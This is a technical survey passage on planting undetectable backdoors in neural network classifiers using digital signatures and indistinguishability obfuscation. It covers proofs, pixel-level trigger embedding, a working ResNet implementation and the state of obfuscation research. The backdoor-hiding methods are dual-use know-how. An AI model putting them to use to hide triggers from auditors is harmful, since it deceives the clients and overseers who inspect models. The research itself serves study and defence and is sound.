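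The signature must cover both $w$ and $y$. If it covered only $w$, a customer who had bought an approval could flip $y$ to create a new backdoored input that gets a denial. If it covered only $y$, a single signature would work for every application.

### Why queries do not reveal the backdoor

The proof is a reduction, like the one for Lamport's scheme. Suppose that an efficient auditor, using queries alone, can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$ with advantage $\varepsilon$. A forger who knows $\mathsf{vk}$ but not $\mathsf{sk}$ can use this auditor as follows:

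1. Train an honest model $h$.
2. Run the auditor. Check each query for a valid signature under $\mathsf{vk}$, and if there is none, answer with $h$.
3. If a query contains a valid signature, stop and output it, together with the message it signs.

The models $h$ and $\tilde h$ agree on every input without a valid signature, so an auditor who never submits a valid signature has no advantage in telling them apart. To gain advantage $\varepsilon$, the auditor must submit a valid signature with probability at least $\varepsilon$, and the forger then succeeds with at least that probability. The forger requests no signatures, so unforgeability makes $\varepsilon$ negligible.

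The argument works for any honest model, so the theorem covers every efficient training procedure, provided the forger has access to training examples.

A similar reduction applies to people who have the weights. The description of $\tilde h$ contains $\mathsf{vk}$ but not $\mathsf{sk}$, so the forger can give them the entire model. Any input they find on which $\tilde h$ differs from $h$ contains a forged signature.

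### Why purchased inputs do not help

The definition of non-replicability by Goldwasser and colleagues lets the real adversary buy backdoored inputs but forbids reusing one as $\tilde x^*$ in the winning pair $(x^*,\tilde x^*)$. The restriction must also cover $x^*$, because otherwise the adversary could win by submitting a purchased input as $x^*$ and the original input as $\tilde x^*$. With this change, the proof has two steps.

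The first step is to show that neither input in the real adversary's pair contains a valid signature, except with negligible probability. Otherwise, a forger could build $\tilde h$ from $\mathsf{vk}$, run the adversary on it, and answer each purchase by asking the signer to sign the corresponding $(w_i,y_i)$. The adversary's input differs from every purchased one, so its message and signature would form a pair that the signer never supplied, which is a forgery.

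The new pair might consist of an old message with a new signature, so the scheme must be strongly unforgeable. Some schemes are not, including ECDSA, a widely used standard. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, and anyone can negate the second to get another valid signature on the same message. With such a scheme, a customer could use one purchased input to make another.

The second step constructs the ideal adversary, which cannot request backdoored inputs. Given $\tilde h$, it generates a fresh key pair $(\mathsf{vk}',\mathsf{sk}')$, replaces $\mathsf{vk}$ in the model with $\mathsf{vk}'$, and runs the real adversary on the result. It can answer all of the real adversary's requests for backdoored inputs because it holds $\mathsf{sk}'$. The new keys have the same distribution as the old ones, so the real adversary succeeds as often as before.

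By the first step, the resulting pair contains no valid signature under $\mathsf{vk}'$, so the two different labels come from $h$ itself. It almost certainly contains none under $\mathsf{vk}$ either, since nobody in this procedure has signed anything with $\mathsf{sk}$. The original $\tilde h$ therefore gives the same two labels, and the pair wins against it too. It follows that

$$p_{\text{ideal}}\ \ge\ p_{\text{real}}-\text{a negligible amount}.$$

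Any new pair a customer finds is therefore an adversarial example for the honest model, and the customer could have found one just as easily without buying anything.

### A signature in a photograph

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each stored in eight bits. A 512-bit signature and one target bit fit into the least significant bits of 513 of these values. The remaining 24,063 bits form $w$, and the signature covers both $w$ and the target bit. Practical signature schemes can sign a message this long because they first compress it to a short hash.

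Changing a least significant bit moves a value by 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all 513 bits change, the Euclidean distance is

$$\frac{\sqrt{513}}{255}\approx 0.089.$$

About half of the bits will usually be right already, which reduces the distance to about 0.063. Even the maximum distance is a root-mean-square change of only 0.0016 per value when spread over all 3,072 values. That is about a quarter of the 0.0065 that Szegedy and colleagues reported for ordinary adversarial examples on a large image network, and nobody would see the difference. But the backdoor is fragile, because a single wrong bit anywhere in the image invalidates the signature.

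### What a reader of the weights learns

The weights of the signature network reveal the verifier but not the signing key. An earlier network that Goldwasser and colleagues cite could decrypt messages with only two layers, but its weights contained the secret key.

A client usually only needs to recognise the backdoor to protect itself. A bank that finds a signature verifier in its loan classifier can remove the verifier and keep the rest of the network, or refuse to pay. The trainer avoids this only if the bank doesn't inspect the network. Kalavasis and colleagues later hid the verifier by obfuscating the whole network.

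The network's depth may also reveal the backdoor, because a signature check translated gate by gate can need many more layers than the classifier beside it. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by adding to each signature a transcript of its verification, which records the value of every gate in the verification circuit. The network then only has to check that each gate's recorded value follows from its recorded inputs. It can make all these checks at once and combine the results with one large AND, so the check has constant depth whatever the original signature scheme.

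Verification uses no randomness, so each pair of message and original signature has exactly one correct transcript. Adding the transcript to the signature therefore creates no second valid signature, but it makes signatures much longer. For a verification circuit with a million gates, the transcript would have about a million bits, too many to fit in the 150,528 least significant bits of a 224 by 224 pixel color image.

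### Shallow verifiers from lattices

Some signature schemes have shallow verifiers without any transcript. Goldwasser and colleagues use one by Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert, whose security rests on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The message $\mathbf m$ is a string of $k$ bits and the signature $\boldsymbol\sigma$ a string of $\ell$ bits. The verification key consists of matrices $A_1,\dots,A_r$ and numbers $u_1,\dots,u_r$, and a signature is valid if

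$$\mathbf m\cdot A_i\cdot\boldsymbol\sigma = u_i \pmod q\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,r,$$

where $q$ is a power of two. Without the restriction to zeros and ones, anyone could solve these linear equations for $\boldsymbol\sigma$. With it, they become hard unless one has the signing key, a special basis for the lattice. Forgers cannot even find approximate solutions, in which every equation may be off by up to $\alpha q$ for a certain $\alpha<1/2$.

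This tolerance suits a neural network, which needs four layers:

1. The first layer multiplies every message bit by every signature bit. A product of two bits is an AND, so each needs one perceptron.
2. The second layer computes, for each equation, the weighted sum of these products minus $u_i$. It then applies the function $\sin(\pi z/q)$, which is zero exactly when $z$ is a multiple of $q$.
3. The third layer tests whether each sine is within $\sin(\pi\alpha)$ of zero.
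4. The fourth layer takes the AND of all the tests.

A small example with one equation, $q=8$ and $\alpha=1/8$, shows how the sine replaces modular arithmetic. Let the message and the signature have two bits each, let the weights of the products $m_1\sigma_1$, $m_1\sigma_2$, $m_2\sigma_1$ and $m_2\sigma_2$ be 5, 6, 2 and 4, and let $u=3$. For the message 10 and the signature 11, the sum is $5+6-3=8$ and $\sin(\pi)=0$, so the network accepts. With the signature 10, the sum is $5-3=2$ and $\sin(\pi/4)\approx 0.71$, which is above the limit of 0.38, so the network rejects.

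Adding this verifier to a classifier of depth $d$ gives a network of depth $\max(d,4)$. But the verifier is wide. With a 256-bit message and a 10,000-bit signature, its first layer alone would have 2.56 million neurons.

Goldwasser and colleagues think that such a network looks more natural than one that runs an arbitrary signature check, but say they could not turn this into a proof. A proof would need an honest training procedure as a baseline, and it is hard to think of one that would produce a network whose first layer multiplies pairs of bits and whose second takes sines of sums with whole-number weights.

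### Inputs that are not bits

The proofs for the signature backdoor assume that every input is a string of zeros and ones. But a neural network accepts any real numbers, so an auditor could submit 0.3 or −7 in place of a bit. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk on joint work with three colleagues, Shamir called the 2022 result "technically correct" but said it had "missed all the fun."

One of the talk's examples shows how much such inputs can reveal. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+x_3-1)$ outputs 1 for the bits 101 and 0 for the other seven combinations, so it checks a three-bit password. To find an $n$-bit password, an auditor limited to bits needs on the order of $2^n$ queries, but one who can use real numbers needs only $n$. Each query sets one coordinate to $n+0.5$ and the rest to 0.5. The output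 is positive if the password bit at that coordinate is 1 and zero if it is 0.

The checksum backdoor is immune to this trick because it first reduces every coordinate to its sign. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the same conversion for signatures on real-valued inputs, and it works perfectly with perceptrons, whose output jumps from 0 to 1. But a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, so some inputs will reach the verifier as fractions of a bit, which the security of the signature scheme does not cover. As Shamir puts it, an attacker wins by finding any real-valued string that the network accepts as a signature.

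In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) show that the problem is real for AES, the standard cipher. They attacked a straightforward ReLU implementation with non-binary inputs and recovered the key every time. Their repair adds neurons that push each input below about 0.33 to 0 and each input above about 0.66 to 1. If any input falls in between, other neurons force the whole output to zero. For a signature verifier, they prove that anyone who finds a real-valued signature that passes can also find an ordinary binary one. The repair adds a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs.

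The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) recovered the first-round key of a repaired AES network with 128 queries. They used an input value that the repair fails to round to a bit, and they found such values in all four common number formats. Limiting inputs to the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step blocks their attack, but it is still unknown whether the whole construction can be proved secure in finite precision. Their attack does not produce forged signatures, because a signature verifier contains no secret key. But a trainer who builds the verifier from ReLU neurons has no complete proof for the network that actually runs.

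### Signatures as a defence

Before signature checks were used to build backdoors, *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) used one to protect a classifier from adversarial examples. The paper starts with a classifier $h$ that has a small error rate but is easy to fool, and changes the task so that every genuine input $x$ comes with a signature on $x$. The new classifier returns $h(x)$ if the signature is valid, and otherwise reports tampering. An attacker who alters $x$ needs a signature on the altered version, which no efficient attacker can find, although exhaustive search would find one given unlimited time.

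In this simple form, only the holder of the signing key could produce examples, and the classifier would need to know the verification key in advance. Garg and colleagues therefore generate a new key pair for each example and include the verification key in the input. To stop an attacker from substituting their own key, the construction encodes the verification key with an error-correcting code, which recovers the original unless the attacker changes a constant fraction of the encoded bits. An efficient attacker who stays below that limit can raise the error rate only negligibly. An attacker with unlimited time needs only the few changes that would fool $h$, plus enough to replace a short signature.

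A classifier that reads traffic signs sometimes has to give an answer, so "Undetectable Backdoors in Neural Networks" also constructs a task where the classifier always gives a label. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against this classifier, but attackers with unlimited time can make its answers no more accurate than coin tosses.

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoor resembles the defence. A valid signature marks an input as genuine in the defence and as the trainer's in the backdoor. Both produce a classifier with adversarial examples that are infeasible to find without the signing key.

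Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If an efficient algorithm can generate the data, and attackers with unlimited time do noticeably better against some classifier than efficient attackers do, then one can efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. A signature backdoor in a robust classifier creates such a gap between attackers, so it requires some assumption about computational hardness.

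### A working implementation

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a signature backdoor for image classifiers. They placed the signature verifier beside the network as a separate block instead of translating it into neurons. The attacker writes a message and its signature into the least significant bits of pixels at fixed positions. The message consists of the image's true label and a text the attacker chooses. A decoder extracts the message and signature from every image. If the signature is valid, the program swaps the highest class score with the score of the class numbered just below the true label.

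They tested the design with ResNet-18, a standard image network. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 images in ten classes, a valid signature reduced accuracy from 92.26 to 0.80 percent. On ImageNet, which has larger images and many more classes, accuracy fell from 80.11 to 1.03 percent. When they put the message and signature in the wrong positions, accuracy matched the clean model's.

They used two signature schemes, Ed25519 and Dilithium2. Ed25519 signatures are 512 bits long, as in the photograph example. Dilithium2, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, has signatures of 2,420 bytes, or 19,360 bits. These are too long for the least significant bits of a CIFAR-10 image, but they fit in a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. Changing all 19,360 bits there gives a Euclidean distance of about 0.55, which is still only about 0.0014 per colour value.

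Ngo and colleagues call their backdoor non-replicable, but their signature covers only the text and the label, not the rest of the image. Anyone who obtains one backdoored image could copy the relevant low-order bits into another image, and the check would still pass. Signing the remaining bits of the image would prevent this. The 2022 construction does so, and its proof relies on it.

The backdoor is also slow. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, decoding took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's answers, but a real client can also measure how long they take. Ngo and colleagues suggest parallel decoding to reduce the delay, and the delay is proportionally smaller for larger networks.

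The owner of a model can use the same verifier to watermark the model, authenticate users and trace leaks. To watermark the model, the owner signs 100 images of handwritten digits and uses a secret key to assign them arbitrary labels. The model returns those labels only when the images come with their signatures, so an auditor who has the signatures can show whose model it is. To authenticate users, the owner has the model give useful answers only to those with a valid key. To trace leaks, the owner gives each customer a copy that returns a different set of labels for the 100 images. Ngo and colleagues simulated this with 100 customers.

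| Use | Accuracy measured on | CIFAR-10, right key or signatures | CIFAR-10, wrong | ImageNet, right key or signatures | ImageNet, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The 100 digit images | 100% | 14% | 100% | 0% |
| User authentication | Ordinary test images | 92.26% | 9.91% | 80.11% | 0.09% |
| Leak tracing | The 100 digit images | 100% | 10.04% on average | 100% | 0.10% on average |

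In the leak-tracing test, the "wrong" columns give a copy's accuracy on other customers' labels. The highest accuracy for any pair of customers was 23 percent on CIFAR-10 and 2 percent on ImageNet, so the owner can easily identify the source of a leaked copy.

In the authentication scheme, users submit the signing key itself along with their images, so whoever runs the model learns it. Sending only a signature would avoid this.

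Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier's weights, but the proof assumes that the verifier stays in place. A thief who has the model's files can delete the verifier. The watermark also fails against distillation, in which a thief trains a new network on the old one's outputs and so never copies the verifier.

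## What indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees and what it costs

Kalavasis and colleagues hide the signature check by obfuscating the whole network, rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but nobody can follow how. Ideally, an auditor with the full weights of the rewritten network would learn nothing that they could not learn by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Cryptographers call this ideal virtual black-box obfuscation. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no method can achieve it for all programs.

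### Why the ideal is impossible

The proof uses the fact that one program can take another program's code as input. The essay *Obfuscation* (2026) summarises this as applying a program to its own code.

Let $a$ and $b$ be secret random strings of $n$ bits. Program $C$ returns $b$ on input $a$ and a string of zeros on every other input. Program $D$ takes another program's code, runs it on $a$ for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is $b$ and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has the code of $C$, however scrambled, can feed it to $D$ and get 1, whereas feeding $D$ a program that always returns zeros gives 0.

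A user limited to queries cannot run this test. They would have to guess $a$ to get a nonzero output from $C$, and they would have to write a program that happens to return $b$ on input $a$ to get a 1 from $D$. With $n=128$, neither is realistic. The code therefore reveals a fact that queries do not, whichever obfuscator produced it. The full proof joins $C$ and $D$ into one program and needs extra work for the case where the scrambled $C$ is too long for $D$ to accept.

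These programs are contrived, but the theorem still rules out a general-purpose tool that a trainer could use to ideally obfuscate any program. It leaves open whether ideal obfuscation is possible for particular simple programs.

### The definition of iO

Barak and his co-authors proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm $i\mathcal{O}$ that takes a circuit and returns another circuit, under two conditions:

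1. For every circuit $C$ and every input $x$, the circuit $i\mathcal{O}(C)$ returns $C(x)$.
2. If $C_0$ and $C_1$ have the same size and $C_0(x)=C_1(x)$ for every $x$, then $i\mathcal{O}(C_0)$ and $i\mathcal{O}(C_1)$ are computationally indistinguishable, with $\lambda$ as the security parameter.

A formal definition in *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025) lets the attacker choose both circuits and retain information about them. An auditor may therefore know every gate of both circuits and still be unable to tell which one the obfuscator received.

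Suppose a bank approves applicants who have an income and either collateral or a guarantor. One circuit computes "income AND (collateral OR guarantor)" with two gates. Another computes "(income AND collateral) OR (income AND guarantor)" with three. A larger circuit usually has a longer obfuscated form, so the length alone could reveal which formula the bank used. To prevent this, the programmer adds a redundant gate to the smaller circuit, for example one that ORs the result with itself. iO then hides the choice of formula.

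With unlimited time, iO is easy. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a method from the 2001 paper, which lists all circuits of the given size that compute the same function and outputs the first in alphabetical order. Both versions of the loan rule then produce the same output. A computer can do this for circuits with three gates, but not for those with a few hundred. The survey *Indistinguishability obfuscation* calls the efficient substitute "pseudocanonicalization". The obfuscator produces a random form that looks the same whichever of the equivalent circuits it started from, rather than finding one standard form.

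If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could replace any circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. This would achieve iO, but one-way functions and digital signatures would not exist. A theorem that needs both iO and signatures therefore has to assume one-way functions separately, as Kalavasis and colleagues do.

### What iO leaves exposed

The definition applies only to pairs of programs that compute the same function, so it does not protect anything that can be learned from the function's inputs and outputs. For example, eight queries are enough to reconstruct the loan rule.

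iO also does not directly protect a secret that every program for the function must contain in some form. Suppose the bank's program rejects ten particular customers, whom it recognises by random 128-bit numbers. Every equivalent program rejects the same ten, so the definition alone does not rule out a reader extracting the list. This weakens one of Kalavasis and colleagues' reasons for obfuscating networks, that the weights can leak trade secrets and training data. iO hides a training record if an equally large network with exactly the same outputs could exist without that record. If the record affects the outputs, the definition does not guarantee that it stays hidden.

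Still, iO hides at least as much as any other way of rewriting a program, provided the program is first padded to the size of the rewritten version. Suppose another obfuscator turns $C$ into an equivalent program $R$. Padding $C$ to the size of $R$ and applying iO to both gives two programs that nobody can efficiently tell apart. Anyone who has $R$ can compute $i\mathcal{O}(R)$, so the obfuscated $C$ reveals nothing that $R$ did not already reveal.

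The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) does not cover two programs that differ on even one input. A backdoored network differs from the honest one on many inputs, so proving that iO hides the backdoor requires another tool.

### Changing code that never runs

In 2014 Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed how to build much of cryptography, including public-key encryption, from iO and one-way functions. Their proofs change parts of a program that never run. These changes don't affect the program's output, so iO hides them.

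The construction needs a pseudorandom generator $G$ that stretches $\lambda$ bits to $2\lambda$ bits, and a function $F_K$ whose outputs look random to anyone without the key $K$. The owner of $K$ must also be able to make a "punctured" key, which computes $F_K$ everywhere except at one chosen point $t^*$. $F_K(t^*)$ must still look random to someone who has only the punctured key.

To encrypt a bit $m$, the sender picks a random seed $r$, computes $t=G(r)$, and sends $t$ and $m\oplus F_K(t)$. The owner of $K$ can compute $F_K(t)$ and recover $m$. The owner publishes an obfuscated program that contains $K$, takes $m$ and $r$, and returns the encrypted message, so that people without $K$ can also encrypt.

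Suppose that an eavesdropper has this program and one encrypted message, which uses $t^*=G(r^*)$. The proof changes what the eavesdropper sees in three steps:

1. Replace $t^*$ with a truly random string. The eavesdropper cannot notice, because the outputs of $G$ look random.
2. Replace $K$ inside the program with a key punctured at $t^*$. A random $t^*$ has at most a $2^{-\lambda}$ chance of being an output of $G$, so the program almost certainly never evaluates $F_K$ there. The old and new programs then agree on every input, and once they have the same size, iO hides the change.
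3. Replace $F_K(t^*)$ in the message with a random bit. The program now contains only the punctured key, so the eavesdropper cannot notice this either.

The final message hides $m$ completely because it combines $m$ with a random bit. Each step changes the eavesdropper's chance of guessing $m$ by a negligible amount, so the original message hides $m$ from every efficient eavesdropper.

The second step removes code that never runs. Kalavasis and colleagues do the reverse to hide their backdoor, adding a dormant branch and then making it reachable.

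### How to build an obfuscator

According to *Obfuscation*, the constructions with the best security proofs build on a decade-old method that starts from functional encryption. In functional encryption, an authority issues a key for a function $F$. Anyone with this key and an encryption of $x$ learns $F(x)$ and nothing else about $x$.

In simplified form, the obfuscator publishes an encryption of the program $C$ with an empty input, along with a key for each input bit. The first key turns this ciphertext into two new ones, one for inputs that start with 0 and one for inputs that start with 1. The user keeps the one that matches their input and applies the next key. After $L$ steps they have an encryption of $C$ with their complete $L$-bit input, and a final key reveals $C(x)$. There are $2^L$ possible inputs, but the user creates ciphertexts along only one path. The method requires a lot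 of computation because every step runs the encryption algorithm inside the decryption algorithm.

Full iO can be built from XiO, a weak obfuscator whose output is only slightly shorter than a table of the program's answers to all possible inputs. A 2016 construction does this by combining XiO with a known kind of functional encryption, and much of the later work has gone into building XiO.

The proofs typically go through the $2^L$ inputs one at a time, because there is no known efficient way to check that two circuits agree on all of them. If an attacker can gain an advantage $\delta$ at each step, the total can reach about $2^L\delta$, so a merely negligible $\delta$ is too large. The constructions assume subexponential security, which means that for some constant $c>0$, an attacker who runs for $2^{\lambda^c}$ steps has an advantage of at most about $2^{-\lambda^c}$. The designer must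 choose $\lambda$ so that $\lambda^c$ exceeds $L$.

### The assumptions

Early candidates relied on multilinear maps, a new kind of algebraic object, and cryptanalysts broke many of them. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction that needs no newly introduced objects. They assume that four well-studied problems are subexponentially hard:

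- **Learning with errors (LWE):** solve linear equations modulo a number $q$ when every right-hand side is slightly wrong.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN):** solve linear equations when most are exact but a small fraction are wrong.
- **A simple pseudorandom generator:** distinguish its output from random bits, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.
- **Decision Diffie–Hellman:** given $g^a$ and $g^b$ in certain groups, tell $g^{ab}$ from a random element.

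In 2022 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai removed LWE from the list of assumptions. Seyoon Ragavan, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan later replaced the generator with a version of LPN in which each equation has only a few unknowns. Both newer constructions still need a relative of the Diffie–Hellman assumption. Neither they nor the original construction would be secure against a large quantum computer, which could find $a$ from $g^a$ with Shor's algorithm.

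Candidates meant to resist quantum computers rely on lattice problems such as LWE. *Candidate iO From Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (Brakerski, Döttling and colleagues, 2020) proposed an encryption scheme that allows computation on encrypted data and splits decryption into two parts. The holder of the secret key produces a hint shorter than the message, and anyone can use the hint to finish decrypting. An obfuscator can publish an encrypted program with a hint that lets anyone decrypt the table of the program's outputs. If the encrypted program and the hint are together shorter than the table, the obfuscator is an XiO.

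*Candidate Obfuscation via Oblivious LWE Sampling* (Wee and Wichs, 2021) built on this idea but needed a new assumption. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Circular Security* (Gay and Pass, 2021) conjectured that a certain encryption scheme stays secure even when the attacker sees encryptions of the scheme's own keys. Samuel Hopkins, Aayush Jain and Huijia Lin soon found counterexamples to both assumptions as stated. The proofs then needed narrower assumptions, though the counterexamples did not break the schemes themselves.

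A newer candidate from 2025, cited in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026), relies on another lattice problem, NTRU, and a new variant of LWE. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) relies on LWE and two newer problems, "private-coin evasive LWE" and "all-product LWE", and treats a hash function as an idealised object. The paper introduces all-product LWE and explains why an attack from 2019 does not apply to it. Shweta Agrawal and three colleagues published counterexamples to several versions of evasive LWE in 2025.

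### New attacks in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers of CIRG, gives the algorithm's running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$ when the number of structured components is fixed and their size $n$ grows. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that the structured versions of LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, stresses that the attack poses no practical threat to the standardised schemes.

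iO is more exposed to such a result than ordinary encryption is, because it needs subexponential security. A running time of $n^{\log_2 n}$ is longer than any polynomial, so an algorithm this slow would not count as an attack under the usual definition of security. But it is far shorter than $2^{n^c}$ for any fixed $c>0$ once $n$ is large. With $n=2^{20}$ and $c=1/2$, the two are $2^{400}$ and $2^{1024}$. An obfuscator that used these structured lattices for speed would therefore lose its proof against quantum attackers.

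The attack does not affect plain LWE, and CIRG adds that other findings in the same release strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The 2025 candidate may be at risk through NTRU, depending on the lattices it uses, since Ryan lists an NTRU-based signature standard among the schemes whose security analysis the result could affect. The attack makes no difference to the construction of Jain and colleagues, because quantum computers already defeat the Diffie–Hellman assumption.

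OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not by itself rule out the hardness that iO needs. The hypothesis held that some standard logic problems with $n$ variables take at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some constant $\delta>0$. An algorithm that takes $2^{n/\log n}$ steps would refute this, but would be compatible with the $2^{\lambda^c}$ hardness that iO needs, since $c$ may be well below 1. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm with the best proven bound is no better than exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

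The US National Security Agency's December 2026 call for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography may matter more. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that common 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier guidance already included the larger keys that the advisory still allows. Jain and colleagues' construction also needs elliptic curves, specifically ones that support an operation called a pairing. Their assumption concerns security as keys grow, so a weakness at one key size would not refute it, but a general method for attacking elliptic curves might.

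### Time and size

The definition requires an obfuscator to run in polynomial time, but the polynomial can be enormous. *Obfuscation* puts the running time of the conservative constructions above $\lambda^{10}$, which is more than $10^{20}$ steps when $\lambda=100$. According to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), running one of these constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

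Implementations have therefore used simpler schemes with weaker security. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015) built a prototype of an early candidate to measure its time and memory use, because its inventors had conceded it was impractical without publishing details. In one of the most ambitious attempts, Shai Halevi and three colleagues (2017) obfuscated programs that read 80 bits of input, four at a time, and switch between just over 100 internal states. To make this feasible, they left out a protection against attackers who mix parts of different inputs. Cryptanalysts later found that the underlying method of encoding whole programs was insecure.

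Even a very small image classifier is far larger than that. A network that reads 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and ten outputs, has 6,272 input bits and performs 101,632 multiplications per image. At roughly 400 logic gates for each 8-bit multiplication and addition, it needs about 40 million gates. ResNet-18, which Ngo and colleagues used, needs nearly two billion multiplications for a 224 by 224 image.

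The full security proof also requires a larger $\lambda$ for longer inputs. With $c=1/2$, the designer of an obfuscated digit classifier would need $\lambda$ to be about $6{,}272^2$, or 39 million, instead of 100. A smaller $\lambda$ might be safe in practice, but the proof would not cover it.

Diamond iO avoids the most expensive part of the usual method. For each wire in a circuit, the user holds an encoding of the form

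$$s(B-mG)+e,$$

where $m$ is the bit on the wire, $s$ is secret, $B$ and $G$ are public matrices, and $e$ is a small error. The user can add encoded bits, and can multiply two of them if they know at least one of the two. The matrix $B$ of the result depends on which circuit they ran. Decryption works only with the matrix of the intended circuit, which stops the user from running some other computation to extract the hidden program. To encode their own input, users multiply together published matrices, choosing one for each bit. This replaces the repeated encryption inside decryption.

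Suegami and colleagues estimate that the new step is at least $2^{118}$ times faster than the one it replaces. The whole scheme speeds up much less, because decryption takes almost all of the total time and the new step takes less than $10^{-31}$ percent of it. If both figures are close to their stated limits, the whole evaluation became only about 300 times faster. These are estimates because the team has implemented only parts of the scheme. They still describe iO as "far from practical".

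### Obfuscators on the market

Software companies have sold or used another kind of obfuscation for decades. Their tools rename variables, reorder instructions and insert junk code, often to stop users from modifying games. The tools run fast enough for real products, but nobody has proved that undoing the obfuscation requires solving a hard problem. *Obfuscation* compares these tools to the Caesar cipher and notes that people regularly break them.

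A newer approach called local mixing tries to make such rewriting secure. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes an obfuscator that adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles the gates, and repeatedly replaces small groups with others that compute the same function. Its designers hope it will earn trust through years of public attacks and repairs, as modern hash functions did. It has no reduction to a known hard problem either, and many earlier attempts to hide keys inside readable code failed.

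Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical" and leave practical versions with heuristic obfuscation as an open direction. Their theorem does not apply to a model that a trainer has obfuscated with a commercial tool. An auditor may be able to reverse that obfuscation and find the signature check, and even if one auditor fails, the bank has no proof that the next will fail too.

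## Backdoors hidden inside obfuscated networks

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, a trainer can hide a signature check in a network even from a client who reads every weight. The resulting backdoor is non-replicable and white-box undetectable. The theorem compares the backdoored network with an honestly trained network that has also been obfuscated, so its importance depends largely on whether that comparison is fair.

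### From a network to a circuit and back

The dishonest trainer takes five steps:

1. Train a network $f$ by any method. It reads $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a score above 1/2 means "approve".
2. Convert $f$ into a Boolean circuit $C$ that reads the first $k$ bits of each number.
3. Insert the backdoor into the circuit.
4. Obfuscate the circuit with iO.
5. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network and deliver it.

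An honest trainer leaves out the third step and performs the other four. Kalavasis and colleagues call this the honest obfuscated pipeline.

To insert the backdoor, the trainer divides the bits of every number into leading bits and low bits. The leading bits of all the numbers together form a message $m$, and the low bits have room for a seed $s$ and a signature $\sigma$. The trainer picks a secret seed $s^*$, computes $r=\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$ with a pseudorandom generator (PRG), and generates a signing key and a verification key $\mathsf{vk}$. The new circuit stores $r$ and $\mathsf{vk}$ and computes

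$$C_r(m,s,\sigma)=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } \mathrm{PRG}(s)=r \text{ and } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m \text{ under } \mathsf{vk},\\ C(m,s,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the score the trainer wants, such as 1 for an approval. To activate the backdoor, the trainer keeps $m$, writes $s^*$ in the place for the seed, and writes a signature on $m$ in the place for the signature, so only low bits change.

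The trainer has to choose $c$ when planting the backdoor, so a backdoor that approves loans cannot also deny them. The trainer could remove this limit by letting one signed bit select the answer, as in the 2022 construction.

### The proof in two steps

iO alone cannot hide the backdoor, because the backdoored circuit can disagree with $C$ on any input that contains $s^*$ and a valid signature. The proof therefore goes through an intermediate circuit that contains the same added code but almost certainly never runs it.

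Suppose that seeds have 128 bits and the generator's outputs have 256. For the intermediate circuit, draw $r$ at random from all 256-bit strings instead of computing it from a seed. At most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings are outputs of the generator, so the probability that any seed matches $r$ is at most

$$\frac{2^{128}}{2^{256}}=2^{-128}.$$

If no seed matches, no input passes the first test, so the added code never runs and $C_r$ computes the same function as $C$. Once the honest trainer has padded $C$ to the size of $C_r$, iO makes the two obfuscated circuits indistinguishable.

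The second step replaces the random $r$ with $\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$, which makes the added code reachable. If an auditor could notice the change, somebody trying to break the generator could take a 256-bit string of unknown origin, build the circuit with that string as $r$, obfuscate it, and give it to the auditor. The auditor's answer would help reveal whether the string came from the generator. They wouldn't need to know $s^*$, because building the circuit requires only $r$.

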